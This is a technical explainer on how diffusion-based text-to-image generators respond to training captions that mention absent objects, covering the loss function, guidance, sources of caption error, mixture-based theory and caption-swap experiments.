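# How text-to-image generators learn from captions that mention things not in the picture

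## How image generators learn from captions, and how captions come to name absent things

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It learns from captioned pictures, usually many millions of them. Most leading systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture remains. The captions are often wrong. Some leave things out, and some contain a false mention, which is a word or phrase that names something the picture does not show. For instance, a photograph of a leash hanging on a hook may have the caption "a dog on a leash", so the generator has to learn from a caption that mentions a dog missing from the picture.

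The generator may learn to draw leashes when a prompt says "dog", or it may learn to rely less on the word. What training rewards explains why either could happen.

### What a training step does

A training step starts with a picture $x$ and its caption $y$. Many systems first compress the picture with an autoencoder, a separate network that maps it to a smaller array of numbers and can map that array back to pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, proposed this arrangement to save computation, and it changes nothing in the logic that follows. The training program then picks a noise level $t$ at random and mixes the picture with random noise $\epsilon$. In the notation of Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, the mixing rule is

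$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that falls from near 1 (almost no noise) to near 0 (almost nothing but noise) as $t$ grows.

The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy picture $z_t$, the noise level and the caption, and outputs a guess at the noise. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the squared difference between the guess and the noise that the program really added, averaged over pictures, captions, noise samples and noise levels:

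$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\tau(y)$ is the caption in numerical form and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to lower the error. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the picture, because $z_t$ and $\epsilon$ together determine $x$.

The formula uses the caption only as an input, a clue to what lies under the noise, and never compares it with the picture. When the leash photograph comes up with its false caption, the right answer is still the noise that the program added to a picture of a leash on a hook. If the network responds to "a dog on a leash" by finding the outlines of a dog in the noise, its error goes up, and the next adjustment makes that response a little weaker. This effect should be greatest at high noise levels, where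 the picture is barely visible and the caption provides most of the usable information, and smaller at low noise levels, where the leash is visible.

Most current systems use a variant called flow matching, according to the survey of recent designs in *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). In its common form, the network predicts the direction from noise to picture instead of the noise. Training still minimises a squared error against a target that comes from the picture alone, so the point about the leash still applies.

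### How the caption reaches the picture

A text encoder, usually a language model already trained on large amounts of text, turns the caption into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Some developers train the encoder together with the generator, as Rombach and colleagues did. Others freeze the encoder, so false captions can change what the generator draws for "dog" but not how the encoder represents the word.

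In the design of Rombach and colleagues, the vectors enter the generator through cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each region of the noisy picture supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and each token supplies a key (a row of $K$) and a value (a row of $V$). The number $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The product of a query and a key measures how well the region and token match. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the region receives the weighted sum of the values. *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the result as a soft alignment between parts of the text and parts of the picture. Newer designs often put text and picture tokens into one sequence and let them all attend to one another. The network still has to learn the alignment itself, because no labels show which region belongs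 to which word.

When a caption names something absent from the picture, the token for it therefore matches no region. Each patch's attention weights over the tokens must still add up to 1, so the patch that shows the leash divides its attention among "dog", "leash" and the small words. If "dog" gets a sizeable share, the training step also adjusts what "dog" contributes to a patch of leash. The model may instead learn to give "dog" almost no weight there.

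### Blank captions and guidance

Developers also train the same network to work without a caption. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) describes a procedure in which, at each training step, the program has a fixed probability of replacing the caption with an empty one. A common probability is 0.1, used in both *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, 2023) and *Moving Alphabet* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). An empty caption contains nothing false about the picture, and training with it teaches the network what pictures in the training set look like in general, so the network can draw something without a prompt.

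The purpose is a sampling trick, classifier-free guidance. At every denoising step the generator makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with the empty caption $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,y) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The number $s$ is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with $w = s - 1$.) At $s = 1$ the formula returns the plain prediction with the prompt. In practice the scale is much higher: Segalis and colleagues sampled at 7.5, and Zeng and colleagues at 12 in their controlled experiments. Suppose the network predicts 0.2 for one number in the array without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At a scale of 7.5 the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Because guidance amplifies a small influence of the text, a picture drawn with it can hide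 how little the underlying network relies on its prompt. Zheng and colleagues reported most of their results at a scale of 1 to keep the effect of guidance out.

### Where false mentions come from

Much of the training text on the web is alt-text, the text that web pages attach to pictures. Segalis and colleagues point out that, under the web's own accessibility guidelines, alt-text should convey a picture's meaning and intent, which need not be a literal description. A portrait's alt-text may name the sitter and the photographer without describing the clothes or background. Some alt-text has no visible connection with its picture. Segalis and colleagues reproduce one example in which "Black Bedroom Furniture Sets" is paired with a picture with no bedroom in it. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper by Betker, Goh and colleagues on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 generator, shows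 a photograph of a quilt and an iron with the alt-text "is he finished", though no "he" is visible.

Errors of this kind are often random caption errors, which are false mentions unrelated to what the picture shows. They can also be systematic caption errors, which recur with a particular kind of picture, as would happen if a furniture shop's slogan appeared in the captions of ten thousand photographs of motorcycles.

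Captioning models are the other source, and a growing one, because many developers now recaption their images, replacing web text with descriptions from a vision-language model, a network that takes a picture and writes text about it. When such a model mentions something that isn't in the picture, the error is called a hallucination. Betker and colleagues trained their captioner to predict each token from the picture and the tokens already written. A word can therefore become likely because the picture shows the thing it names, or because the word follows naturally from the sentence so far, which is how a hallucination can arise.

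Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, separated the influence of the picture from that of the preceding words in an earlier generation of captioners. They trained one model to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict words from the preceding words alone, then checked which model's predictions the captioners' mistakes resembled. One captioner described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" where there was no fork. The picture-only model had predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model's top prediction was "fork". Another caption described a woman talking on a phone as sitting on a bench that wasn't there. Captioners that hallucinated more tended to make the mistakes that a language model would make.

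Two later papers give similar evidence. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) gives examples of baseline captioners adding an absent surfboard, frisbee, beach umbrella or kite. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) scored captions by how often their false objects appear together with the other objects mentioned, and found that captions with hallucinations scored higher.

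A captioning model trained on many pictures of dogs on leashes can mention a dog when a picture shows only a leash. It would tend to repeat this error on other pictures of leashes, which matters for training. A captioner's hallucinations are therefore likely to be at least partly systematic, unlike the random errors created by shuffling captions among pictures in an experiment.

A true caption can become false when the training program crops the picture. For example, a caption written for the whole photograph may mention a dog that the crop cuts off. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by giving their captioner the cropped square.

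### False mentions, omissions, precision and recall

A caption can also fail by leaving something out. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, call this omission and distinguish it from hallucination, which in their usage also covers actions the caption gets wrong. If a picture shows a leash on a wall hook, the caption "a hook on a wall" omits the leash, while "a dog on a leash" invents a dog. An omission leaves the network to infer the missing detail from other clues, but doesn't supply a wrong clue.

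Two quantities keep the failures separate:

- Caption precision is the share of a caption's statements that are true of the picture. False mentions lower it.
- Caption recall is the share of the picture's content that the caption states. Omissions lower it.

Suppose the leash photograph has the caption "a dog on a brown leash beside a door", but there is no dog in the picture. Three of the four stated details (dog, leash, brown, door) are true, so precision is 75 percent. If a full list of the picture's content had twelve entries, recall would be 3 out of 12, or 25 percent. Such a list exists only in artificial settings. Zheng and colleagues can count exactly because they generate videos of moving letters from known attributes. They note that full recall has no fixed meaning for real footage, because the desired level of detail varies.

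Under the scoring rules in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021), human raters mark a caption down for precision when it asserts something that the picture neither contradicts nor guarantees. They do not mark it down for recall when it omits a detail that readers would assume anyway, such as the red color of a double-decker bus.

A caption's measured precision depends on the unit of counting. Zheng and colleagues count single attributes, while Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, count sentences and treat a sentence with a few wrong details as false. A caption with five sentences, forty details and one error is 97.5 percent precise by details but 80 percent precise by sentences. A precision of 50 percent may therefore describe much milder damage when it is counted by sentences than when it is counted by details.

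### Two ways to go wrong

The first mechanism is wrong association, in which a word becomes linked to whatever its falsely captioned pictures have in common. If many photographs of leashes have "dog" in their captions but no dog in the picture, each training step on them adjusts the network to uncover a leash when the caption contains "dog". Eventually the prompt "a dog" produces leashes on hooks. The effect's strength depends on how many pictures captioned "dog" do show dogs, since the loss averages over all of them.

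The second mechanism is weakened conditioning, in which the model relies less on its text input and drifts toward what it would draw without a prompt. If "dog" appears in captions for pictures of leashes, an empty street and a bowl of soup, the word becomes less useful for predicting what lies under the noise, and the network's best guess moves toward the one it would make with a blank caption. The effect may be limited to "dog", or it may spread if the network learns to discount captions in general. Both mechanisms can operate in the same model, and for a single image-caption pair, the first adjustment of the weights may look identical under either.

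The two mechanisms produce different faulty pictures and need different fixes. Under wrong association, the prompt "a dog" repeatedly produces the same mistake. Stronger guidance should make it worse, because the difference between the two predictions now points toward leashes. The fix is to correct the captions of the leash photographs or remove "dog" from them. Under weakened conditioning, the prompt "a dog" produces a mix of whatever is common in the training set, perhaps with a slight tendency toward dogs. Stronger guidance may then help. In the earlier arithmetic, if the prediction with the prompt falls from 0.3 to 0.25, doubling the scale to 15 still brings the result to 0.95. Further training on a modest set of accurate captions might also restore the network's reliance on text, without anyone having to find each false "dog". Real networks don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but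 a developer who misjudges the mechanism could easily change the guidance scale in the wrong direction.

### Measures of the damage

Most of the usual measures can show that generated pictures are wrong, but not how. If a prompt asks for a dog, a picture of a leash and a picture of an empty street both count as failures to draw one.

- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of a large set of generated pictures with those of real ones, using features from an image-recognition network; lower is better. It never looks at the prompts, so a model can score well on it while ignoring its text.
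- CLIP score rates how well a picture fits a text. CLIP is a pair of encoders that map pictures and texts to comparable vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, often multiplied by 100. Yu and colleagues caution that it may miss errors that are subtle and infrequent.
- Compositional benchmarks test prompt adherence, that is, how far a generated picture shows what the prompt asks for, detail by detail. T2I-CompBench, which Cheng and colleagues used, has a vision-language model answer questions about colour, shape and texture, an object detector check positions such as left and right, and CLIP judge interactions between objects.
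- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures in decibels how closely a picture matches a reference pixel by pixel; higher is better. It makes sense only where the prompt fixes the pixels almost completely, as in the moving-letter videos of Zheng and colleagues, who compute it over the letters alone. Their autoencoder's own losses cap that score at about 22 to 23 decibels.

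## What the training objective predicts

An ideal network has unlimited capacity and has reached the lowest possible loss on unlimited data. The loss function alone determines how such a network would respond to false captions. No real generator is ideal, but the ideal case shows when to expect each mechanism, and anything a real generator does that the ideal case doesn't predict needs a separate explanation.

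### An ideal network draws from a mixture

When the penalty is a squared error and the right answer varies, the best guess is the average of the right answers. Suppose a noisy picture with a certain caption could equally well have come from any of five training examples, and the noise at one position is 1 in four of them and 0 in the fifth. Guessing 0.8 gives the lowest expected loss. An ideal network therefore returns the average noise over all the training examples that could lie behind its input:

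$$\epsilon^*(z,t,y)=\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\mid z_t=z,\,y]=-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_z\log p_t(z\mid y)$$

Here $p_t(z\mid y)$ is the probability density of noisy pictures at noise level $t$ among training examples with the caption $y$. The gradient of its logarithm, called the score, is the direction of change that most quickly makes $z$ more typical of those examples. The second equality is a standard result about Gaussian noise. It matters because a sampler that follows the exact score from pure noise to a clean picture produces each kind of picture as often as it occurs with that caption in training. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) explains that when some training labels are wrong, ordinary training converges on the score for the labels as given rather than the true ones.

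Now take the prompt "dog", and let $h$ be the share of pictures with that caption that show no dog. Those pictures split into a true part and a false part, so

$$p(x\mid \text{word})=(1-h)\,p_{\text{true}}(x)+h\,p_{\text{false}}(x)$$

This is a mixture, a distribution made by sampling from several others in fixed proportions. With probability $1-h$ the ideal network produces a picture like those for which "dog" was true, and with probability $h$ it produces one like those for which "dog" was false. The formula holds whatever caused the errors, and $1-h$ is the caption precision of the word "dog".

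Wrong association and weakened conditioning both follow from the training objective, and they differ only in $p_{\text{false}}$, the distribution of images with false captions. If the errors are systematic and all the false captions belong to photographs of empty leashes, the prompt "dog" produces a leash on a hook with probability $h$, the error rate. This is wrong association. If the errors are random, $p_{\text{false}}$ is close to $p(x)$, the distribution of the whole training set, which the network also samples from when the caption is blank. The network then behaves as if it had no prompt with probability $h$, which weakens conditioning. Some errors fall between these cases, such as those of a captioner that adds dogs to its captions for pictures of leashes, kennels, parks and sofas. A developer therefore cannot predict the mechanism from $h$ alone.

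The ideal network also draws each output from one part or the other, rather than blending a dog with a leash. A developer who looks at a hundred outputs should therefore see mostly good pictures of dogs and some pictures with no dog at all.

The formula applies to whole captions, not individual words. If captions mention an absent dog only when they also mention a leash, an ideal network will sometimes draw an empty leash for "a dog on a leash" but will always draw the dog for "a dog on a beach". It could also learn that captions in one captioning model's style are less reliable than others, and follow prompts in that style less closely.

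### Why the errors act at high noise

The mixture describes finished pictures. Na and colleagues work out what it implies for the network's prediction at each noise level. In their setting every picture has a true class $Y$ and a given label $\tilde Y$, which may be wrong. Their Theorem 1 is

$$\nabla_z\log p_t(z\mid\tilde Y=\tilde y)=\sum_{k} w_k\,\nabla_z\log p_t(z\mid Y=k),\qquad w_k=p(Y=k\mid\tilde Y=\tilde y)\,\frac{p_t(z\mid Y=k)}{p_t(z\mid\tilde Y=\tilde y)}$$

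where $k$ runs over the true classes. The left side is the score that the network learns from the wrong labels. The right side is a weighted average of the clean scores, the ones it would have learned from correct labels. The proof takes three steps:

1. Adding noise to a mixture of pictures gives a mixture of noisy pictures in the same proportions.
2. The gradient of the logarithm of a density is the gradient of the density divided by the density, so the learned score is a sum of gradients, one for each class, over a common denominator.
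3. Multiplying and dividing each term by its own class's density turns it into a weight times a clean score.

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Each weight $w_k$ is the probability that the picture under the noise really belongs to class $k$, given the label and the noisy picture (the paper's Proposition 2). So the weights change with the noisy picture and the timestep, even if the error rate is the same for every picture in the class.

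A toy case shows how much the weights change with the noise level. Let a "picture" be a single number, +1 for a dog and −1 for an empty leash, and let 20 percent of the pictures captioned "dog" be leashes. At a high noise level, with $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, noisy dogs centre on 0.1 and noisy leashes on −0.1, but the noise has a spread of about 1, so the two are almost impossible to tell apart. The leash score has a weight of 19.7 percent at $z=0.1$ and 20.3 percent at $z=-0.1$, so at both points the network averages dog and leash in roughly the proportions of the captions. At a low noise level, with $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$, the centres are at about 0.95 and −0.95 and the noise has a spread of about 0.3. The leash weight is then about 4 in a billion at the dog centre and practically 1 at the leash centre.

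Na and colleagues plot the same pattern for two clusters of points in a plane, with an error rate of 20 percent. The weights are near-certain at small timesteps and close to 0.8 and 0.2 almost everywhere at large ones. They also estimated the weights for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, after randomly giving 40 percent of the pictures a wrong label. At high noise, the class with the largest weight was correct about 60 percent of the time, the same rate as the given labels.

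False captions therefore cause errors early in generation, when the image is mostly noise and the score points partly toward leashes. Small differences in the starting noise then determine whether the image develops into a dog or a leash. Once a leash is visible, the word "dog" no longer affects the ideal network's output, and the network completes the leash well.

The noise level at which a false caption stops affecting the prediction depends on the size of the detail it mentions. A false mention of a dog stops having an effect fairly early in denoising, once the noisy image shows whether there is a dog. A false colour for the dog's collar can keep affecting the prediction until the noise is low enough to reveal a collar.

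### Errors that depend on the picture

The theorem assumes what Na and colleagues call class-conditional label noise, meaning that among pictures of the same true class, whether a label is wrong does not depend on the particular picture. For example, the pictures falsely captioned "dog" must be a representative sample of all the pictures with no dog. *DELTA* (2025) re-derives the theorem under the same assumption. The assumption holds by construction when a researcher flips labels with a random number generator.

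Captioning models break this assumption because their false mentions tend to fit the rest of the picture. They are far more likely to mention a nonexistent dog when the picture shows a leash than when it shows a bowl of soup. Na and colleagues say the assumption is why their corrected training method produced a modest visible gain on clothing photographs taken from websites.

The mixture survives without the assumption. Na and colleagues start from a general identity in which each component is the distribution of pictures with true class $k$ *and* given label $\tilde y$, and they use the assumption only to drop the label from that description. Leaving it in and splitting the pictures into a true and a false part, the same three steps give

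$$\nabla_z\log p_t(z\mid\text{word})=(1-w)\,\nabla_z\log p_{t,\text{true}}(z)+w\,\nabla_z\log p_{t,\text{false}}(z)$$

where $w$ is the probability that the word is false, given the noisy picture. The argument about high noise carries over unchanged.

If we assume that mislabelled pictures look like any others of their class, a table of how often each class gets each label is enough to predict what the network will draw. Without that assumption, we also need to look at the pictures behind the false captions, since two captioners with the same 20 percent error rate on "dog" could lead to quite different generators. The pictures correctly captioned "dog" can be skewed as well. A captioner probably recognises large, well-lit dogs more reliably than a small one asleep under a table, in which case the ideal network will draw large, well-lit dogs.

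### Dogs, leashes and guidance

Suppose a training set has 1,250 pictures with the caption "dog", and 250 of them show no dog. Without guidance (a scale of 1), an ideal network given the prompt "dog" leaves out the dog 250 times in 1,250, or 20 percent of the time. That figure is the same whatever the 250 pictures show instead.

With guidance it makes an enormous difference. The usual simplified account is that guidance at scale $s$ samples from

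$$p_s(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\left(\frac{p(x\mid\text{word})}{p(x)}\right)^{s}$$

The ratio in brackets measures how much more common a kind of picture is under the caption "dog" than in the training set overall. At a scale of 3, the formula cubes this ratio.

Suppose the 250 pictures are all the empty-leash pictures in the training set. Dogs are 1 percent of the training set and 80 percent of the pictures with the caption, a ratio of 80. For empty leashes, the shares are 0.25 percent and 20 percent, also a ratio of 80. Cubing the ratios raises both by the same factor, so leashes stay at 20 percent of the output at this or any other scale.

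Now suppose the 250 are a random selection of dogless pictures. Dogless pictures make up 99 percent of the training set and 20 percent of the pictures with the caption, so their ratio is about 0.2, compared with 80 for dog pictures. Cubing the ratios gives dog pictures a weight of 0.01 × 80³ = 5,120 and dogless pictures a weight of 0.99 × 0.202³, or about 0.008. The share of dogless outputs falls from 20 percent to about 2 in a million.

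When captions omit things that are in the picture, guidance can make the generator less likely to produce what the user asked for. In the earlier example with 250 empty leashes, if the captioner overlooked half of the 1,000 dogs, only 500 of them would have the caption "dog". Without guidance, one third of the outputs would then be leashes. The ratio would be 67 for dogs and 133 for leashes, so a guidance scale of 3 would raise the share of leashes to two thirds.

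A short rule covers all of these cases. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio for a kind of picture is proportional to $r$, the share of pictures of that kind whose captions contain the word. Guidance at scale $s$ then changes the odds of a false picture against a true one as follows:

$$\text{guided odds}=\text{unguided odds}\times\left(\frac{r_{\text{false}}}{r_{\text{true}}}\right)^{s-1}$$

The table shows the share of outputs without a dog under this rule. Its last row adds a captioner that mentions an absent dog in only half of the empty-leash pictures.

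| Pictures with a false "dog" | Dogs with the caption "dog" | Scale 1 | Scale 3 | Scale 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 250 empty leashes | 1,000 of 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 250 random dogless pictures | 1,000 of 1,000 | 20% | 0.0002% | practically 0 |
| All 250 empty leashes | 500 of 1,000 | 33% | 67% | 98% |
| 250 of 500 empty leashes | 1,000 of 1,000 | 20% | 6% | 0.3% |

Stronger guidance worsens a wrong association only if captions include "dog" more often for pictures of just a leash than for pictures of dogs. If the word appears in the captions of all dog pictures but only half of the leash-only pictures, leash-only images gradually disappear from the output as guidance increases, even though the caption errors are just as systematic. The effect of guidance therefore depends as much on how often captions of dog pictures include "dog" as on how often the word is accurate.

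Random errors do little harm under this rule. If 9,000 random pictures without dogs had the caption "dog" alongside the 1,000 pictures that do show dogs, 90 percent of those captions would be wrong. At a scale of 3, only about 7 percent of the outputs would lack a dog.

If the false part resembles the whole training set, its score is the one the network uses for a blank caption. The gap between the prompted and blank predictions, which guidance multiplies by $s$, then points in the same direction as it would with clean captions, but its length is multiplied by $1-w$. At high noise, when the subject is determined, $w$ is close to $h$. With 20 percent random errors, a guidance scale of 7.5 therefore acts in this phase like a scale of 6 on a cleanly trained network, and a developer could compensate by raising the scale to about 9.4. If the false part contains empty leashes, the gap points partly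 toward leashes, and a larger scale also increases the pull toward them.

### How closely real guidance follows the rule

Real samplers don't draw from $p_s(x)$, even when their scores are exact. At each noise level, the guided prediction matches the score of a distribution of this form, but one made by adding noise first and then raising to a power. A correct sampler for $p_s$ would need to raise to a power first and then add noise, which gives a different result. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) show this in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* with an example they can solve exactly, in which the data are single numbers with a bell-shaped distribution. At a guidance scale of 3, $p_s$ has a variance of 0.5. DDIM, a common sampler that adds no fresh randomness after the starting noise, produces a variance of 0.25, and DDPM, which adds new noise at every step, produces about 0.39.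 *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) also distinguishes the reweighting at a fixed noise level from what a whole sampling run produces.

For samplers of the DDIM type, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the missing factor. The true output distribution is $p_s(x)$ times

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12 s(s-1)\int g^2(t)\,\lVert \text{prompted score}-\text{blank score}\rVert^2\,dt\right)$$

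where the integral runs along the path that leads to $x$ and $g$ sets how fast the process adds noise. Pictures lose probability if the prompted and blank predictions disagreed strongly on the way to them. For the example, this means that empty leashes stay at exactly 20 percent only if the paths to leashes and to dogs build up equal disagreement. Nothing guarantees that.

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case much like that of the empty leashes, using two classes that never overlap. Every picture in a class is equally certain to have its label, so the simplified formula gives the same distribution at every guidance scale. Actual guidance still pushes samples to the edge of their class, as far as possible from the other class. By analogy, guidance could shift the balance between dogs and leashes toward whichever looks less like the rest of the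 training set, and would probably make both more stereotyped.

Another result suggests that strong guidance could make leashes appear less often. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) study prompts that cover several distinct kinds of picture in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*. They find that strong guidance at high noise pulls the canvas toward the weighted average of the kinds, which lies nearer to the most common kind, so fewer runs end up at the rarer ones. Guidance doesn't shrink the region from which a run would reach a rare kind, but the early pull keeps most runs out of it. In this example, leashes are the rare kind, at 20 percent.

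Jin and colleagues assume, however, that the blank-caption distribution is a single bell curve, and the share of leashes depends heavily on that assumption. In the table, leashes stay at 20 percent because the blank prediction reflects that empty leashes are a quarter as common as dogs in the training set. If the blank prediction is too coarse to reflect this and gives both kinds equal weight, the same formula at a scale of 3 cuts leashes from 20 percent to about 1.5 percent. In the case with the overlooked dogs, it cuts leashes from 33 percent to 11 percent instead of raising them to 67.

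Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that coarseness is the realistic assumption, since networks draw much worse pictures without a prompt than with one. In their exact solution for a prompt with several kinds of picture, guidance exaggerates the features of each kind while concentrating the output around one point, the picture the sampler makes from a starting noise of zero. They also prove a limit on this concentration. In their one-dimensional example with two equally common kinds, both survive at a guidance scale of 20.

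The prediction for random errors looks much safer. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proves that, for mixtures of bell-shaped clusters, guidance makes every sample more recognisable as a member of the requested class but reduces variety. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) finds that an older form of guidance, which uses a separate classifier, pushes samples away from the boundary where the classifier is uncertain. A classifier trained on random errors can still tell dogs from everything else, but one trained on the empty leashes has no boundary between dogs and leashes, because both always have the label "dog", so guidance can't push samples away from one. Guidance should therefore remove most of the damage from random errors, though the figure of 2 in a million is not a forecast for any real generator. The theory cannot predict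 what guidance does to leashes unless we know how good the blank prediction is.

### Where a real network may depart from the ideal

An ideal network learns what each caption predicts independently of the others. If "cat" appears only in captions of pictures that contain cats, captions that mention absent dogs don't affect what the network draws for "cat". A real network processes all words with the same weights and is trained on most long captions only a few times. If a large share of all captions is wrong, reducing the influence of text in general may lower the loss sooner than learning which words are unreliable. The prompt "cat" would then also produce pictures closer to those of a blank prompt. This general weakening of conditioning doesn't follow from the mixture formula, and it should worry developers most because correct captions for cats would not prevent it. It seems unlikely in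 the example, where 250 of 100,000 captions are false, and much more plausible when half of them are.

Associations could also spread between related words. A text encoder gives "dog", "puppy" and "hound" similar vectors because people use the words in similar ways, and a network tends to respond similarly to similar inputs. If the generator learns to draw leashes for "dog", it may also draw them for "puppy", even if every caption with "puppy" was accurate. Accurate captions for puppies can also make the generator more likely to draw a dog for "dog". An ideal network would show neither effect, because it would treat "puppy" as a separate caption.

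Limited data can also change the guidance calculation, because a network may memorise its training pictures. The random errors became harmless because the network treated the 250 pictures as a sample of dogless pictures in general. If it instead memorises those 250 pictures with their captions, each one always has the caption "dog" and so has the same ratio of 80 as a real dog. Guidance then leaves them at 20 percent of the output, just like the leashes. Na and colleagues point out that deep networks can overfit even to entirely random labels. Memorisation is less likely when the network sees each picture only a few times.

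Finally, garish or distorted pictures at a high guidance scale are not evidence of bad captions, because a real network's scores contain errors unrelated to captions, and guidance can enlarge them. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any amount of score error, however small, there are cases in which strong enough guidance leads outside the range of real pictures. *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance* (2026) shows that with exact scores and fine enough steps, guided samples end up within the range of the requested class, at least for classes with a simple convex shape.

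### Three tests

*What replaces the missing object.* Failures that share some content, such as leashes, suggest a wrong association, while failures that look like the same network's blank-prompt pictures suggest weakened conditioning. The comparison with blank-prompt pictures is essential because a captioner that invents dogs in a dozen different settings would produce varied failures that could look random. The comparison is best made without guidance, which may already have removed one kind of failure and left another. This test depends less on assumptions about the network than the other two do.

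In the ideal case, correctly captioned words don't suffer under either mechanism. If "cat" gets worse after training on captions that falsely mention dogs, the network has begun to discount text in general. If "puppy" gets worse, the generated pictures are needed to identify the cause. Leashes mean that the association has spread to a synonym, while generic pictures mean that the text has lost influence. The test requires an experiment that leaves some words correctly captioned. Shuffling whole captions among pictures damages every word, so there are no clean words left for comparison.

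Raising the guidance scale can help distinguish random caption errors from wrong association. If the errors are random, most of the pictures that lack the object should disappear as the scale rises from 1. Other measures may not recover fully. On CIFAR-10 with 40 percent random label errors, Na and colleagues' corrected model matched its labels better than an ordinary model at equal picture quality, even with guidance. A fault that persists or grows under guidance points to wrong association, unless the faulty pictures are near copies of training pictures, which would suggest memorised random errors. A fault that disappears is much weaker evidence, because it can vanish at a scale of 7.5 even though the network has learned to associate "dog" with leashes. Guidance removes the leashes in that case if the captioner invented dogs in only some of the leash pictures, or if the network's blank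 prediction is coarse.

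## Experiments that swap whole captions at random

A simple way to study false captions is to take a training set with mostly accurate captions, give some pictures the captions of other pictures, and train a generator on the result. The leash photograph, for example, might get the caption "a bowl of soup on a wooden table". Chen and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind covered in this report and found that a small amount of swapping made their generators better.

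### The experiment

Chen and colleagues trained more than 50 models. The main ones were latent diffusion models, trained from scratch at 256 × 256 pixels on either ImageNet-1K or CC3M. ImageNet-1K sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, so its "captions" are only class labels. CC3M pairs about three million web pictures with cleaned-up alt-text.

For ImageNet, the researchers picked pictures at random and changed their labels to another random class. For CC3M, they repeatedly drew two pictures at random and swapped their captions. They did this for 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10, 15 and 20 percent of the data. Each affected picture kept the same wrong label or caption throughout training.

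Each model then produced 50,000 pictures at each of many guidance scales between 1.5 and 10. The CC3M models received prompts from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. Besides FID and CLIP score, the researchers used the Inception Score, which is high when an image classifier confidently assigns each picture to one class and the pictures together cover many classes. They also measured image precision (the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones) and image recall (the share of real pictures that fall within the range of generated ones). These two measures are unrelated to caption precision and recall.

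Corrupting up to 7.5 percent of the captions improved most measures. FID fell, Inception Score and CLIP score rose, the pictures became more varied, and fewer were near copies of training pictures. At higher levels of corruption, almost every measure got worse again, although the Inception Score and one measure of variety sometimes stayed higher than for the model trained on clean captions. The pattern also appeared with a second sampler, a transformer-based generator, and a fast generator distilled from Stable Diffusion.

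Most of these results, including all the CLIP scores, appear in the paper only as graphs. One table gives scores for two ImageNet models at several points in training, using a guidance scale of 2.5. After 150,000 steps, the clean model had an FID of 10.12 and an Inception Score of 170.2, while the model with 2.5 percent wrong labels had 8.98 and 175.8. Chen and colleagues write that the benefit starts very early, but their table doesn't really support this. The clean model was ahead on both measures at 50,000 steps, and the corrupted one was consistently ahead only from 75,000.

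### What the measures can detect

The Inception Score, FID, and image precision and recall are all computed without the prompt, so a generator that drew a perfect cat for every "dog" and a perfect dog for every "cat" would score as well as one that drew the right animal. The reported gains are therefore mainly in realism and variety. FID can improve simply because a model draws a wider range of pictures.

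The CLIP score, the only main measure that compares pictures with prompts, also rose. Its rise is evidence against a large loss of prompt adherence at 7.5 percent or less. But the score is an average over thousands of prompts, and it is available only for the models trained on captions.

Guidance probably also hid some of the damage. The lowest scale in the experiment was 1.5. Under the simplified guidance rule, an ideal network trained on ImageNet with 5 percent random label errors draws the wrong class 5 percent of the time at a scale of 1, but only about 0.04 percent of the time at 1.5. Even with 20 percent errors, it draws the wrong class only about 0.4 percent of the time at 1.5. So something else must explain the worse results at high corruption, perhaps just that the network had fewer good examples to learn from. Zheng and colleagues found a sharp loss from slight corruption in their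 moving-letter videos, which may be partly because they used no guidance and directly measured how well the output followed the caption.

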